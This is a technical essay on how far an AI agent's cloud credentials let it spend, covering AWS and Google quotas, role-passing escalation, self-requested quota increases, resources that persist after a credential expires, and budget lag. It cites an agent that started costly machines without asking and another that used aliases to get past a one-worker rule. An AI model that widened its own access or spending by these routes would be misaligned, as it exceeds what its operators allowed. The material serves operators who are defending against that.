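*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* argues that the operator drew the wrong lesson, and that the agent needed a human supervisor more than a rate limit. But a human did answer the agent during the incident, when it asked for permission to write to a repository. Nothing required it to ask before starting machines, so the supervision did not cover the expensive step. The post also recommends setting Claude Code's max-budget-usd option, but that limits only spending on calls to the language model,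 so AWS charges would not count towards it.

The EC2 quota would have been the simplest effective limit on the machines. The m8g family is one of the standard families, so with the default quota of 5 vCPUs, EC2 would have refused to start even the first 48-vCPU machine. With a quota of exactly 240 vCPUs, the agent could have built its first stack but no copies in the same region, and the machines would have cost about $260 a day at US prices. Each vCPU on machines of this type costs a little over $1 a day, so an operator can quickly convert a daily budget into a quota.

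EC2 enforces the quota when a machine starts, so if the five machines ran together in one region, the DN42 account's quota there must have been at least 240 standard vCPUs, 48 times the documented default. Either the operator had requested an increase, or AWS had raised the quota automatically because of earlier use.

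## How the boundary moves after the credential is issued

An estimate of B uses the permissions and quotas in place on the day the operator makes it. Both can change later, and in the DN42 account the EC2 quota had probably already changed. The provider and colleagues make some of these changes, but an agent can also cause them, sometimes with permissions that appear unrelated to computing power.

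### A new machine with its own role

An agent that creates a machine can attach a role to it. Programs on the machine then have the role's permissions, which may be wider than the agent's.

On AWS the agent needs a permission called iam:PassRole for this. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* explains the sequence:

1. The agent sends the request that creates the machine and names the role in one of the parameters.
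2. The service checks that the agent may create the machine and may pass this particular role.
3. The role must be in the same account as the agent's principal. Its trust policy, a list of who may use it, must include the service.
4. The service obtains temporary keys for the role, and programs on the machine can use them.

AWS checks a caller's permission to pass a role when the caller creates a resource with that role or gives an existing resource a different one. It doesn't check again each time the service uses the role, and it leaves the administrator to compare the role's permissions with the caller's. In AWS's example, Alice isn't allowed to use S3, AWS's storage service. If she can pass a role that allows S3 actions, a service can carry out those actions for her.

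Suppose the agent in the 2-vCPU container may start EC2 machines in one region, where the quota is 5 vCPUs, and may pass any role in the account. Its own permissions give B = 7 vCPUs. If one of those roles can create and run Lambda functions, the agent can start a small machine with that role and a start-up script that creates the functions. This raises B to about 5,800 vCPUs, even though the agent's key still has no Lambda permission.

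The role can also change after launch. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* lists separate actions for attaching a role to a machine and replacing that role, so a machine that looked harmless at launch may later have a stronger role. An agent that is allowed to edit a function's code doesn't need to pass a role, because the permissions of the function's existing role apply to any code the agent puts there.

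Google Cloud's equivalent is the iam.serviceAccounts.actAs permission. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, a user who has this permission, along with permission to create the machine, can attach a service account to it. Jobs on the machine then run as that account. As on AWS, Google Cloud checks whether the user may use the identity, and the administrator has to consider what the identity can do.

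Some Google services used to skip this check. App Engine, which hosts web applications, let users deploy under its default service account without the permission, and Google's managed version of the workflow scheduler Apache Airflow accepted any service account in the project. Google Cloud now requires the check, but organisations whose users depended on the old behaviour keep it until an administrator turns it off. The App Engine and Compute Engine default accounts automatically receive the Editor role, which Google calls highly permissive.

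Checks on the purchase of a machine don't detect a role passed to it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, payment and delivery can all be correct even if the machine arrives with an administrator's credential.

An operator can reduce the risk by naming the exact roles an agent may pass and the services it may pass them to. AWS advises against a wildcard, which allows every role in the account, and warns that filtering roles by tag is unreliable. CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, has no entry for passing a role, so an auditor has to look for the role in the record of the call that created the machine or function.

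### New keys, projects and accounts

A second key to the same identity adds nothing to B, but it may last longer than the original. On Google Cloud, a user with permission to create service account keys can generate a private key that has all of the account's access and doesn't expire by default. An agent with a one-hour token and this permission could give itself access that lasts until somebody deletes the key. If the key belongs to a different service account, B also grows to include whatever that account can reach.

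AWS gives each new account its own default quotas in each region. With a default of 5 standard EC2 vCPUs per region, one account can run 50 vCPUs across ten regions, and ten more accounts would add 500. The increase for Lambda is harder to predict because new accounts start with reduced quotas.

An organisation may also have arranged for new accounts to start with higher quotas than the defaults. AWS offers a quota template, a list of increases that AWS requests for each new account in the organisation. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview* suggests automating such requests when a customer creates a project, although Google still has to approve them.

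Few agents need to create accounts. Only an AWS organisation's management account can add accounts to it, so an ordinary account's administrator can't. Google requires a separate permission to create projects. Both providers also cap how many accounts or projects a customer can have. An operator can usually prevent an agent from creating either by making sure its credential doesn't include these permissions.

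Services outside the cloud account are harder to check. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that uses four aliases to enrol four free workers, although its policy allows only one. None of this costs money, so a spending limit would not detect it.

### Quotas that rise

A customer can ask for a higher quota through a web console or an API. The two providers differ mainly in how they name the permission.

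| Route | Permission needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, single request | servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease | Usually an automated process for smaller increases, AWS Support for larger ones |
| AWS, automatic management | servicequotas:StartAutoManagement, to switch it on | An automated process |
| Google Cloud, single request | cloudquotas.quotas.update | Google |
| Google Cloud, quota adjuster | cloudquotas.quotas.update, to switch it on | Google |

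In every row, the provider decides whether to approve the increase. None of these processes requires a second person in the customer's organisation to agree, so an agent with permission to request an increase can enlarge its own boundary if the provider accepts. The DN42 agent's full-access key would have included this permission, so if a quota of 5 vCPUs had stopped its first machine, the agent could have asked for 240.

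It is unclear whether AWS would have granted that automatically. AWS's *Requesting a quota increase* (China regions edition) says that AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to Support, but gives no figure for "smaller". AWS's *RequestServiceQuotaIncrease* (2019) describes a setting that makes AWS mark a request as not approved instead of opening a support case for it. A program could use this setting to try increases that no AWS employee reviews.

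Google may grant part of a quota increase request while it considers the rest. Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* gives an example in which a program detects that a project is using 19 of its 20 CPUs in a region and requests a quota of 100. The quota rises to 50 while the review continues.

Quotas can also rise without anyone submitting a request. In November 2025, AWS announced that its quota service could adjust values automatically as usage grows, if the customer opts in (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*, the system requests an increase when use exceeds 80% of a quota, and again above 95%. In this mode, the customer gets a usage warning only at 95%. Not every quota qualifies, and approval may be stricter than for a manual request. Monitoring can take up to 24 hours to begin after the customer switches it on, according to AWS's *Service Quotas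 Automatic Management frequently asked questions*.

Google's quota adjuster typically raises a quota by 10–20% when peak use approaches it. It covers many quotas, including those for processors, graphics processors and the number of virtual machines, but Google Cloud offers it only to projects with enough usage history. Eight increases of 10%, or four of 20%, would double a quota. An agent that keeps filling its quota would keep triggering increases. Google can refuse to go beyond a certain value, which the customer doesn't know in advance.

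These systems don't reverse the increase when demand falls. If a company raises its quota to 1,000 vCPUs for a load test in March and uses only 50 in May, an agent could use the remaining 950 in May, far more than before the test. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* (2023) suggests considering lower quotas when usage falls, partly because of the risk from compromised credentials. The AWS quota console form accepts only values above the current one, so customers have to lower a quota another way, such as by asking Support. Google customers can set a lower value themselves through the API.

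Operators can prevent an agent from requesting quota changes. AWS's *Identity and access management in Service Quotas* explains that an explicit deny overrides any allow, so a rule that denies quota requests works even if another policy gives the agent broad access. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Service Quotas* shows that an operator can restrict requests to particular services or quotas. The rule should also stop the agent from turning on or changing automatic quota management, and every role the agent can pass needs the same rule.

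On Google Cloud, an operator can set a manual cap that the quota adjuster won't change. Anyone with the cloudquotas.quotas.update permission can change the cap, so it is only reliable if that permission is restricted. Denying an agent the permission doesn't prevent quota increases if someone else has enabled the adjuster for an uncapped quota, because the agent's usage can still trigger them.

### Resources that create resources

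The earlier formula for total use, R × (T + D), holds only if nothing the agent leaves behind can create more resources. Several ordinary services violate that condition.

An autoscaling group is a set of machines whose number the provider keeps between a minimum and a maximum. The agent makes one call to create the group, and EC2 Auto Scaling launches the machines under its own role. The agent needs permission to pass that role only if it explicitly names the role. Suppose the agent sets a minimum of ten machines with 4 vCPUs each. If a colleague terminates one, the service starts a replacement, and the group stays at 40 vCPUs until somebody changes its settings or deletes it.

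An agent might schedule a function that starts a 4-vCPU machine every hour to process new data, without setting the machines to shut down. After a day, 24 machines are running, using 96 vCPUs. They fill a 256-vCPU quota after 64 hours, long after a typical agent session has ended.

In Kubernetes, a cluster operator is a program that watches for certain objects and creates whatever they describe. An agent might have permission only to create "database" objects, but the operator could respond to each one by starting three pods with 8 vCPUs each, using the operator's own permissions. Each object would then add 24 vCPUs, and unless a quota applies, the agent could create as many objects as the cluster can hold. Someone reading the agent's permissions could easily conclude that its share of the cluster is zero, because those permissions don't mention pods.

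Any existing quotas still apply to these resources. Machines in an autoscaling group count towards the account's EC2 quota, so the group doesn't raise the maximum number of vCPUs in that region. But the group removes the time limit, because the work can continue without an active agent or credential.

### What remains after a credential expires

When a credential expires, the provider refuses further calls that use it. Existing resources stay, because they belong to the account.

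Suppose an agent has a key that works for one hour, and in that hour it starts a machine with a role, creates the autoscaling group above and schedules the hourly function. A day after the key expires, the machine is still running and obtaining fresh keys for its role. The group has used 960 vCPU-hours and the function has started another 24 machines. Withdrawing the agent's permission to pass roles would not affect any of this, since AWS checked that permission when the agent created the resources.

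Cleaning up has to follow a certain order. If the operator terminates the machines first, the autoscaling group replaces them. A safer order is:

1. Revoke the agent's credential, any keys it created, and the permissions of the roles it attached to machines and functions.
2. Delete the schedules, autoscaling groups and objects that cause other programs to create resources.
3. Terminate the remaining machines, then delete their disks, addresses and load balancers.

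The operator also has to find every resource the agent created, directly or indirectly. Searching the API log for the agent's principal returns the call that created the autoscaling group, but the calls that launched the group's machines appear under the service's role. The search also misses machines that the scheduled function starts. The operator therefore has to search for each new identity as well, including roles that appear only as a parameter in another call.

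### Why no general test exists

An agent can combine these mechanisms. For example, it might pass a role to a machine, use the machine to create a key and use the key to reach another project. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no program that reads a system's permissions can correctly determine, for every possible protection system, whether an agent could ever obtain a particular right.

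Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A system has a fixed set of commands. A command can require certain rights in certain cells, and can then add or remove rights or create or delete subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it.

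The proof shows that such commands can imitate any computer program, with the table as its memory. Because commands can create new subjects, the table can grow as large as the program needs. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the commands so that the right appears only if the program finishes. A method that always answered the safety question would therefore also determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

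The theorem does not rule out answers for particular systems. The three authors also showed that the question is decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. It is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, since the table then has a finite number of possible states. The theorem does not establish that AWS's or Google's permissions are complex enough to cause the problem. If an agent can't create roles, edit policies or open accounts, either directly or through another identity, the set of identities it could use is finite and a program can search it.

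The theorem also allows a method that sometimes reports that an agent might obtain a right when it can't, as long as the method never misses a right the agent could obtain. Zhu and Wang use both approaches. They limit their system to types of resource with decidable rules. When the system cannot determine what a new resource allows, it must assume a safe upper limit or reject the resource, which stays in quarantine until it does one or the other.

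### An overestimate for a chain of three roles

Suppose the agent's container has 2 vCPUs and the account has three roles. The agent's own role, *worker*, can start EC2 machines in one region, where 5 vCPUs are unused, and can pass the *build* role. The *build* role can create Lambda functions in the same region and pass the *deploy* role. The *deploy* role can start EC2 machines in three other regions, each with 64 unused vCPUs.

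The operator starts with the agent's role and adds every role that role can pass, assume or impersonate. The operator repeats this for each added role until there are no new roles to add. This always ends if the number of roles is fixed. Finally, the operator applies the formula for B to the whole set of roles.

| Role | How the agent could reach it | vCPUs it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *worker* | It has this role from the start | 2 in the container, 5 on EC2 | 7 |
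| *build* | By passing it to a machine | 5,790 on Lambda | 5,797 |
| *deploy* | By passing it to a function | 192 on EC2 | 5,989 |

An operator who read only the agent's own permissions would have stopped at 7.

The method overestimates the boundary because it ignores every condition attached to a permission. For example, the *worker* role might be allowed to pass *build* only to Lambda but be able to create only EC2 machines. The agent then can't use *build* or anything after it, so the true boundary is 7 vCPUs. The estimate is more than 800 times too high, but the operator can correct it by checking that one link. If the operator had assumed without checking that the link was unusable, and been wrong, they would have missed 5,982 vCPUs.

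The estimate is safe only if the search includes every kind of link. Links include editing the code of a function that already has a role and logging in to a machine that has one. Google Cloud has a less obvious kind. If service account A has the implicitDelegation permission on service account B, and B can create access tokens for service account C, then A can obtain a token for C without having one for B. A search that checked only for permission to create tokens would miss this link.

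Some permissions make the search open-ended because they allow changes to the roles being searched. If any role in the chain can create roles or edit policies, the operator should assume that the agent can reach every quota in the account. If a role can request quota increases, the operator has to treat that quota as unlimited unless the provider has stated a maximum. Removing these permissions from every role in the chain makes the search finite again, but its result is valid only until somebody changes a role, a policy or a quota.

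## Permissions that cannot count and quotas that cannot tell agents apart

If an agent's boundary is too large, an operator can tighten the agent's permissions or lower the account's quotas. A permission check allows or refuses one request, regardless of how many came before it. A quota limits the total, but it counts everyone's use in an account or project together. Neither control can express a rule such as "this agent may run at most four machines".

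### The thousandth request

AWS collects the facts for each permission decision in a record called the request context. According to AWS's *Processing the request context*, the record holds the principal, the action, the resource, and details such as the resource's tags, the time, and the sender's IP address. AWS compares it with every policy that applies. The record doesn't include how many machines the principal has already started.

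AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* includes a policy that restricts the size of machines, which AWS suggests as a way to control costs. Its main rule has four parts:

- **Effect:** allow
- **Action:** RunInstances
- **Resource:** any machine in one account and region
- **Condition:** the machine type is t2.micro or t2.small

Both types have one vCPU. Suppose an agent under this policy sends the same request for one t2.small a thousand times. AWS allows each request because the type is on the list. The requests differ only in details such as the time, and the policy has no condition on those. EC2 separately refuses launches once the account's quota is full, but a quota of 1,000 vCPUs would allow all thousand machines.

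One RunInstances call can start many machines, so the agent doesn't need a thousand requests. The conditions AWS lists for restricting a launch include machine type, region, disk image, subnet and tags, but not the number of machines. AWS does let a policy limit the number of Dedicated Hosts, which are physical servers reserved for one customer, but the limit applies to each request separately. An agent limited to two hosts per request could still get a hundred by making fifty requests.

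A policy can also require the agent to tag every machine it starts. The tags help someone count the machines later, but the policy checks only that each request includes a tag.

Speed is probably one reason for this design. A provider can run checks that need no history on many servers at once. To enforce a total, those servers would need a shared, up-to-date count before allowing each request.

### What a quota counts

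A quota does keep a total. AWS applies it to all EC2 launches in an account, whichever principal sends the request. On Google Cloud, most quotas apply to a project, the unit in which customers group their resources, and all the applications in the project share them. In Google's example, a request for ten more virtual machines fails in a project that already has 99 of its permitted 100, although there is room for one.

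The table compares the scope of the main quotas with what a single credential can reach. An Azure subscription is roughly equivalent to an AWS account. An Anthropic workspace is a division of an organisation's API use.

| Provider | Unit over which the main quotas count | What one credential can reach |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | One account in one region | All regions of its account unless a policy restricts it, and other accounts that grant it access |
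| Google Cloud | Usually one project, often in one region or zone; sometimes a folder of projects or the organisation | Every project, folder or organisation in which its principal has a role |
| Azure | One subscription in one region | A single resource, a resource group, a subscription or a group of subscriptions |
| Kubernetes | One namespace | One namespace or the whole cluster |
| Anthropic's model API | The organisation, separately for each class of model, with optional lower limits for a workspace | One workspace, or every workspace its user or service account can access |

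In every row, one credential can reach several units that the provider counts separately, while many credentials can share a single unit.

### Services that count per user

BigQuery, Google's service for querying large data sets, is an exception. On-demand customers pay for the amount of data their queries read. Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* describes one daily quota for the whole project, 200 TiB by default, and another that applies separately to each user and service account. The per-user quota is unlimited until an administrator sets it.

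In Google's example, a project has ten users, one of them a service account, with a project quota of 50 TB a day and a per-user quota of 10 TB. Suppose each user has read 4 TB, which leaves 10 TB for the project. The service account then reads 6 TB more and reaches its own limit. When another user reads the last 4 TB, BigQuery stops for all ten users, although eight of them have read only 4 TB each.

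The per-user quota failed to protect those eight because ten allowances of 10 TB add up to twice the project quota. At 5 TB each, no user could have taken another's share. But Google Cloud states that an administrator cannot set a custom quota for a single user or service account, so a low limit for an agent also applies to every analyst and reporting job in the project. An agent that can act as three other service accounts also has four allowances, so in this example it can read up to 40 TB, subject to the project quota. Unverified user comments on the Google Issue Tracker also describe people reading about twice their limit.

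Anthropic's API can approximate a separate quota for each key. *Creating and managing workspaces in the Claude Console* explains that each API key belongs to the workspace where the customer created it, and that Anthropic checks both the workspace's and the organisation's limits on every request. If a workspace contains only one agent's key, the workspace's limits apply to that agent alone.

### Several agents under one quota

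Suppose an account has an EC2 quota of 256 vCPUs in one region. The company's production system uses 120 at night and 200 during the day. Four agents that run tests can start machines in the same account. One night each agent starts machines with 34 vCPUs and leaves them running, which uses up the 136 that were free. In the morning the production system needs 80 more vCPUs and can't get any.

The company's customers are harmed first, because the website slows down or fails. The cause is also hard to find, because all the agents' requests succeeded and the error appears in the production system's log.

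A different quota would not prevent this. The agents could take 380 vCPUs overnight under a quota of 500, or 80 under a quota of 200, and the production system would be 80 short either way. If the agents use everything that is free at night, the shortage equals the difference between production's lowest and highest use, whatever the quota, so the operator needs a limit on the agents' share.

Agents can also exhaust a shared quota without using much computing power. AWS limits an account to 15 Lambda management requests a second and doesn't raise that limit. An agent that lists the account's functions in a tight loop can use all of them. An engineer trying to deploy an urgent fix then gets errors, even though the agent has cost the company almost nothing.

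Spending caps can have the same effect. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation on the Build tier can spend at most $1,000 a month on the API. If an agent spends that by the tenth of the month, requests from the organisation's customer-service chatbot also fail until the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit.

### One credential across several quotas

Suppose an account's quota for standard On-Demand machines is 64 vCPUs in each of ten regions. AWS's *Spot Instance Limits* describes separate vCPU limits in each region for Spot Instances, which are spare capacity sold at a discount. If those limits are also 64, an agent with an unrestricted RunInstances permission can use twenty quotas, or 1,280 vCPUs in total, when an operator who looked up one quota would have expected 64.

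Alarms on individual quotas may not help. If an alarm goes off at 80% of each quota, the agent can run 51 vCPUs under each of the twenty quotas, or 1,020 in total, without triggering any. At the price of the DN42 agent's machines, the On-Demand half alone would cost about $550 a day.

The account's owner pays for this. Production systems are safe as long as the agent leaves enough quota in their regions, so the problem is less likely to show up as an outage. Machines in a region where the company normally runs nothing are especially easy to overlook.

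Model APIs divide their limits in a similar way. Under Anthropic's lowest listed set of standard limits, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can each produce up to 400,000 output tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A key that can use all three can therefore produce 1.2 million tokens a minute. The monthly spending cap is harder to avoid because it covers all models together.

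A company can buy access to Anthropic's models through AWS, but according to AWS's *Rate limits*, Anthropic manages the rate limits for this service itself, outside AWS's quota systems. Somebody who adds up the quotas in the AWS console would therefore miss them.

### Scopes that partly overlap

A quota can count part of an agent's use together with part of other people's. Suppose a company stores its sales data in project A and gives that project a BigQuery quota of 20 TiB a day. Analysts in project A read 12 TiB on a normal day. The agent can run queries in project A and in project B, which is idle and has the default quota of 200 TiB a day.

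BigQuery counts a query toward the quota of the project that runs it, even if the data belongs to another project. Google Cloud mentions running a query from another project as an option for users who have reached their quota. The agent can therefore read 8 TiB of sales data through project A and 200 TiB through project B. The company's limit on its sales project covers less than 4% of what the agent can read.

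If the agent reads its 8 TiB in project A first, an analyst who uses slightly more than usual gets an error. Whoever pays for project B gets a bill for the rest.

Limits on Anthropic's workspaces can leave similar gaps. An organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute might restrict its agents' workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for other workspaces. This works if the agents' keys belong to the restricted workspace. But Anthropic also has keys that let the caller name a workspace with each request, and an agent with such a key could use the remaining 10,000 through any other workspace that its user or service account can access.

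Anthropic warns that a spending limit on the default workspace might not count or stop sessions in Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. If an operator set the limit at $200 in an organisation with a $1,000 monthly cap, the agent's direct API calls would stop at $200, but its hosted sessions might continue until the organisation reached $1,000. Every team in the organisation would then lose access.

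### A resource without a useful quota

S3 has no quota on the total amount of data in an account. Suppose an agent backs up a 10 TB data set every night by making a full copy, and never deletes an old one. After 30 days the copies total 300 TB and cost about $6,600 a month at US list prices, and each new copy adds about $220 a month. The agent's container sends only the copy requests, because S3 moves the data itself.

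No production system fails, and AWS doesn't refuse any request. The company pays more each month until somebody looks at the bill or the storage.

Some quotas are too high to usefully limit one agent. AWS Lambda's durable functions save their progress so they can pause and continue later. In the Northern Virginia region, AWS allows 10 million of them to be in progress at once by default, and each can save up to 100 MB, so together they could store a million gigabytes. A quota this high may protect AWS from overload, but it would do little to limit a small company's bill.

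### The least-privilege objection

Least privilege is a long-standing rule in computer security that each identity should have only the permissions its work requires. A security engineer could reasonably say that the problems above come from ignoring this rule. A narrower key, for example, would have prevented the DN42 incident without any new kind of limit.

Good arguments support this view. AWS lets an operator attach a session policy to temporary credentials, so that one task gets only part of a role's permissions. An organisation can also set maximum permissions for whole accounts. Most importantly, an operator can give an agent access to existing resources only. AWS gives an example policy that allows a user to start and stop two particular machines. If an agent has only these permissions, its container has 2 vCPUs and each machine has 4, its boundary stays at 10 vCPUs however many requests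 it sends.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, argue that such permissions are insufficient for agents. They write that a policy typically either allows or denies a principal an operation on a resource. They point out that an agent's reasoning is unpredictable, so an operator who gives it a lasting credential has to trust everything it later decides to do.

The argument's examples are destructive actions, such as deleting a database or opening a network port, so they don't show that policies fail to limit quantity. The argument also understates what existing policies can do, since they can check much more than the operation and the resource.

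A better test is to add conditions one at a time and calculate the boundary after each. The table covers a hypothetical account with unused quotas of 256 On-Demand and 256 Spot vCPUs for standard machines in each of ten regions.

| What the agent may launch | Most vCPUs at one time |
|---|---|
| Any standard machine in any of the ten regions | 5,120 |
| Any standard machine in one region | 512 |
| On-Demand machines only, in one region | 256 |
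| On-Demand t2.micro and t2.small machines only, in one region | 256 |
| The same machines, in one subnet with 11 free addresses | 11 |

Restricting the region and the method of purchase reduces the boundary by 95%. Restricting the machine type does not reduce it, because enough small machines fill the same quota. That restriction still rules out machines with graphics processors and saves money, since a t2.small costs about $0.55 a day, roughly half as much per vCPU as the DN42 agent's machines.

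These conditions remove whole terms from the sum for B, but they don't reduce the unused quota in the remaining terms, and one remaining term can be large.

The last row of the table limits the number of machines through the supply of network addresses. A subnet is a range of these addresses, and in an ordinary subnet every machine needs at least one. The smallest subnet AWS offers has 16 addresses, of which AWS reserves five. AWS includes a policy that allows launches in only one subnet, and if that subnet is the smallest size, the agent can have at most 11 machines. The policy still doesn't count machines, but launches fail once the addresses run out. A stopped machine keeps its address, so the agent cannot accumulate stopped machines as it could under the vCPU quota.

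This is the best reply for somebody who wants to rely on policies alone, but it works only with something in limited supply. Names are sometimes limited in this way. AWS gives an example of a policy that allows a principal to create one storage bucket with a particular name, and because bucket names are unique, only one such bucket can exist. That bucket can hold any amount of data, however, so the policy doesn't limit the bill. A subnet is a crude limit because the next two sizes allow 27 and 59 machines, and it works only if the agent cannot create other machines or services elsewhere. Lambda functions, for example, don't need an address in the customer's subnet unless somebody connects them to it.

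The strength of the objection therefore depends on the agent's job. An agent that restarts a known set of servers needs no permission to create anything, so ordinary least privilege is enough. An agent that runs load tests may need two machines on Monday and forty on Tuesday. If the operator decides that it should never have more than forty, least privilege includes that limit, but a launch policy has no condition that can express it.

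## Budgets and alerts: how much is spent before they act

A budget counts virtual machines, functions, storage and model calls in dollars, so an operator can set one amount for an account without knowing which services an agent will use. Permissions cannot express such a total, and quotas split it into separate counts. But a budget lags behind spending, because a provider works out what a resource cost only after the customer has used it.

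### What a budget reads and what it can do

AWS Budgets uses billing data that AWS updates at least once a day. It updates budget figures up to three times a day, usually 8–12 hours apart, and AWS warns that costs can exceed the threshold before it sends a notification.

The customer can narrow a budget with filters, for example to one service or to one member account of an organisation. The budget then misses any spending that the filter excludes. For example, a budget that counts only resources with a certain tag leaves out the cost of any resource that an agent forgets to tag.

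Alerts can respond to actual or forecast spending. AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, so a new account has only alerts on actual spending at first. AWS sends each actual-spending alert once per period, when spending first reaches the threshold. If a runaway job triggers the alert on the 3rd of the month and another job runs away on the 20th, the second triggers no new alert unless spending reaches a higher threshold that the operator has also set.

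A budget can also trigger an action. In AWS's example, the action attaches a policy that denies permission to create more resources. The policy doesn't stop resources that are already running, and it must cover every role the agent can reach, not just its own. Other actions stop virtual machines or databases. If the machines belong to an autoscaling group, the group restarts or replaces them, so AWS advises adding a second action that removes the permissions of the role the group uses.

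Customers can install Budget Controls for AWS, an open-source add-on that AWS designed for beginners. A tag on each resource determines whether the add-on informs the owner, stops the resource or terminates it. The default is to inform the owner, and an agent that can edit tags could change a resource back to that setting.

### The overshoot formula

The billing lag is the time between the use of a resource and its appearance in the billing data that budgets read. The agent can keep spending throughout the lag, and afterwards until a person or an automatic action stops it. The most it can spend beyond the budget is:

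overshoot = spending rate × (billing lag + reaction time)

The formula for the overshoot doesn't include the budget amount, so an agent can overshoot a $100 budget by as many dollars as a $5,000 budget. A lower budget reduces total spending but not the overshoot.

The highest spending rate comes from the same quotas as the effective resource boundary, with each unused quota multiplied by its price. In the earlier Lambda example, 1,000 executions with 10,240 MB each use 10,000 GB of memory. AWS charges for Lambda by the GB-second, and its long-standing list price in Northern Virginia is $0.0000166667 for functions on x86 processors. At that price:

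- The functions cost about $0.167 a second, or $600 an hour.
- Over a billing lag of 24 hours they cost $14,400.
- The charge for starting the executions adds about two cents a day.

Functions on AWS's Arm processors cost a fifth less. Lambda's free monthly allowance of 400,000 GB-seconds would last 40 seconds. An agent would spend a $100 budget in ten minutes, and the operator might learn of this a day later, when it had spent $14,500. The DN42 agent's first five machines would have cost about $260 over the same delay.

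An alert on an event has a much shorter lag because CloudTrail records API calls within minutes, and a rule can turn the record into a message. The table applies different lags and reaction times to the same $600 an hour. Its one-hour lag matches the hourly budget updates that Snowflake, which hosts databases for analysis, offers to customers who accept higher computing costs for the budget itself (*Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently*, 2025).

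| Control | Lag | Reaction time | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with an automatic action | 24 hours | None | $14,400 |
| Budget with an email, read an hour later | 24 hours | 1 hour | $15,000 |
| Budget with hourly data and an automatic action | 1 hour | None | $600 |
| Creation alert, operator at a desk | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $150 |
| Creation alert, operator asleep | 5 minutes | 8 hours | $4,850 |

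The creation alert reduces the overshoot by about 99% during working hours, but by about two-thirds when the operator is asleep, because spending continues for the eight hours it takes them to react. An automatic response would remove this delay, but it would also act on functions that colleagues create for good reasons.

A creation event also doesn't include a cost. If an agent creates a function on Monday and runs a thousand copies on Tuesday, the alert arrives on Monday, before those copies have cost anything. CloudTrail doesn't log ordinary Lambda invocations unless the customer turns that on.

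The formula can also be used to find the highest spending rate an operator can allow. If the operator can tolerate an overshoot of $500 and the lag is 24 hours, the agent must spend no more than about $21 an hour, which pays for 34 Lambda executions of this size. A budget with a one-day lag is useful only if a quota or another limit keeps the rate that low.

### Hard stops

A hard stop cuts off usage when spending reaches a limit, without waiting for the customer to respond. AWS and Google Cloud both introduced one in 2026. In AWS's version, a project is one AWS account plus settings for sharing it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026).

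| | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One project | One service in one project |
| Services | All services in the project | Gemini API, Agent Platform, Cloud Run, Cloud Run functions |
| Effect at the limit | AWS stops all the project's resources | Google blocks new requests and finishes those in progress |
| How it ends | The owner raises the limit | At the start of the next month, or when somebody lifts it |
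| Availability | Gradual release, new customers only | General since November 2026 |

According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google shortens the lag by estimating costs from list prices, ignoring discounts, instead of waiting for the final charges. Nambi (2026), a Google product manager, claims in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services trigger within minutes. PPC Land reports that an earlier cap, which covered only the Gemini API, had a delay of about ten minutes. At $600 an hour, a ten-minute delay costs $100. Google still bills the customer for spending past the cap and recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

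The narrow scope is the larger problem for an agent with broad permissions. The caps don't cover virtual machines, so an agent can start them without any cap on the spending. An agent that can use all four covered services in three projects has twelve separate caps, so it can spend $1,200 if each cap is $100. The caps also reset every month. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that in the preview, a block lasted until somebody lifted it. Now a forgotten job that keeps sending requests resumes on the first of the month and spends the full amount again.

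AWS's limit is broader. AWS describes it as the most a customer will pay for the project in a month, before tax. The limit must be at least $20. When the owner of a paused project reactivates it, AWS calculates the new minimum limit from the month's spending plus any usage it did not charge for. This suggests that AWS doesn't bill usage above the limit, at least while the project is paused. The customer's overshoot would then be zero, because AWS would bear the cost of its own lag.

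AWS also offers optional controls that act earlier. They block new resources about seven days before the project would reach its limit, then pause idle resources at about five days and the most expensive active ones at about four. This schedule suits a forgotten machine whose cost grows slowly, but an agent spending $600 an hour reaches a $1,000 limit in 100 minutes.

Pausing can also destroy resources and data. The early control for expensive resources copies virtual machines' disks, then terminates the machines. If AWS pauses a whole project and the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

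Azure has long had a spending limit for subscriptions that run on free or included credit. The limit disables the subscription's services when the credit runs out, and the customer can't choose the amount. As of 2025, ordinary pay-as-you-go customers had only budgets, which send alerts or start the customer's own scripts.

On any of these platforms, an agent that can manage budgets can weaken them. Google Cloud has a separate permission for configuring spend caps, and AWS lets only a project's owners manage its limit. An operator should give the agent neither that permission nor owner access.

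### A $14,000 bill for model calls

Someone with a stolen key can run up as large a bill as a runaway agent without creating any machines. InfoQ's article on agents and billing guardrails describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its virtual machines and used them to call Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models. One day's charge was $14,000, roughly 28,000 times the usual daily cost. The agency had used the keys for an experimental chatbot, which ran on a cheap model and should have cost less than $100.

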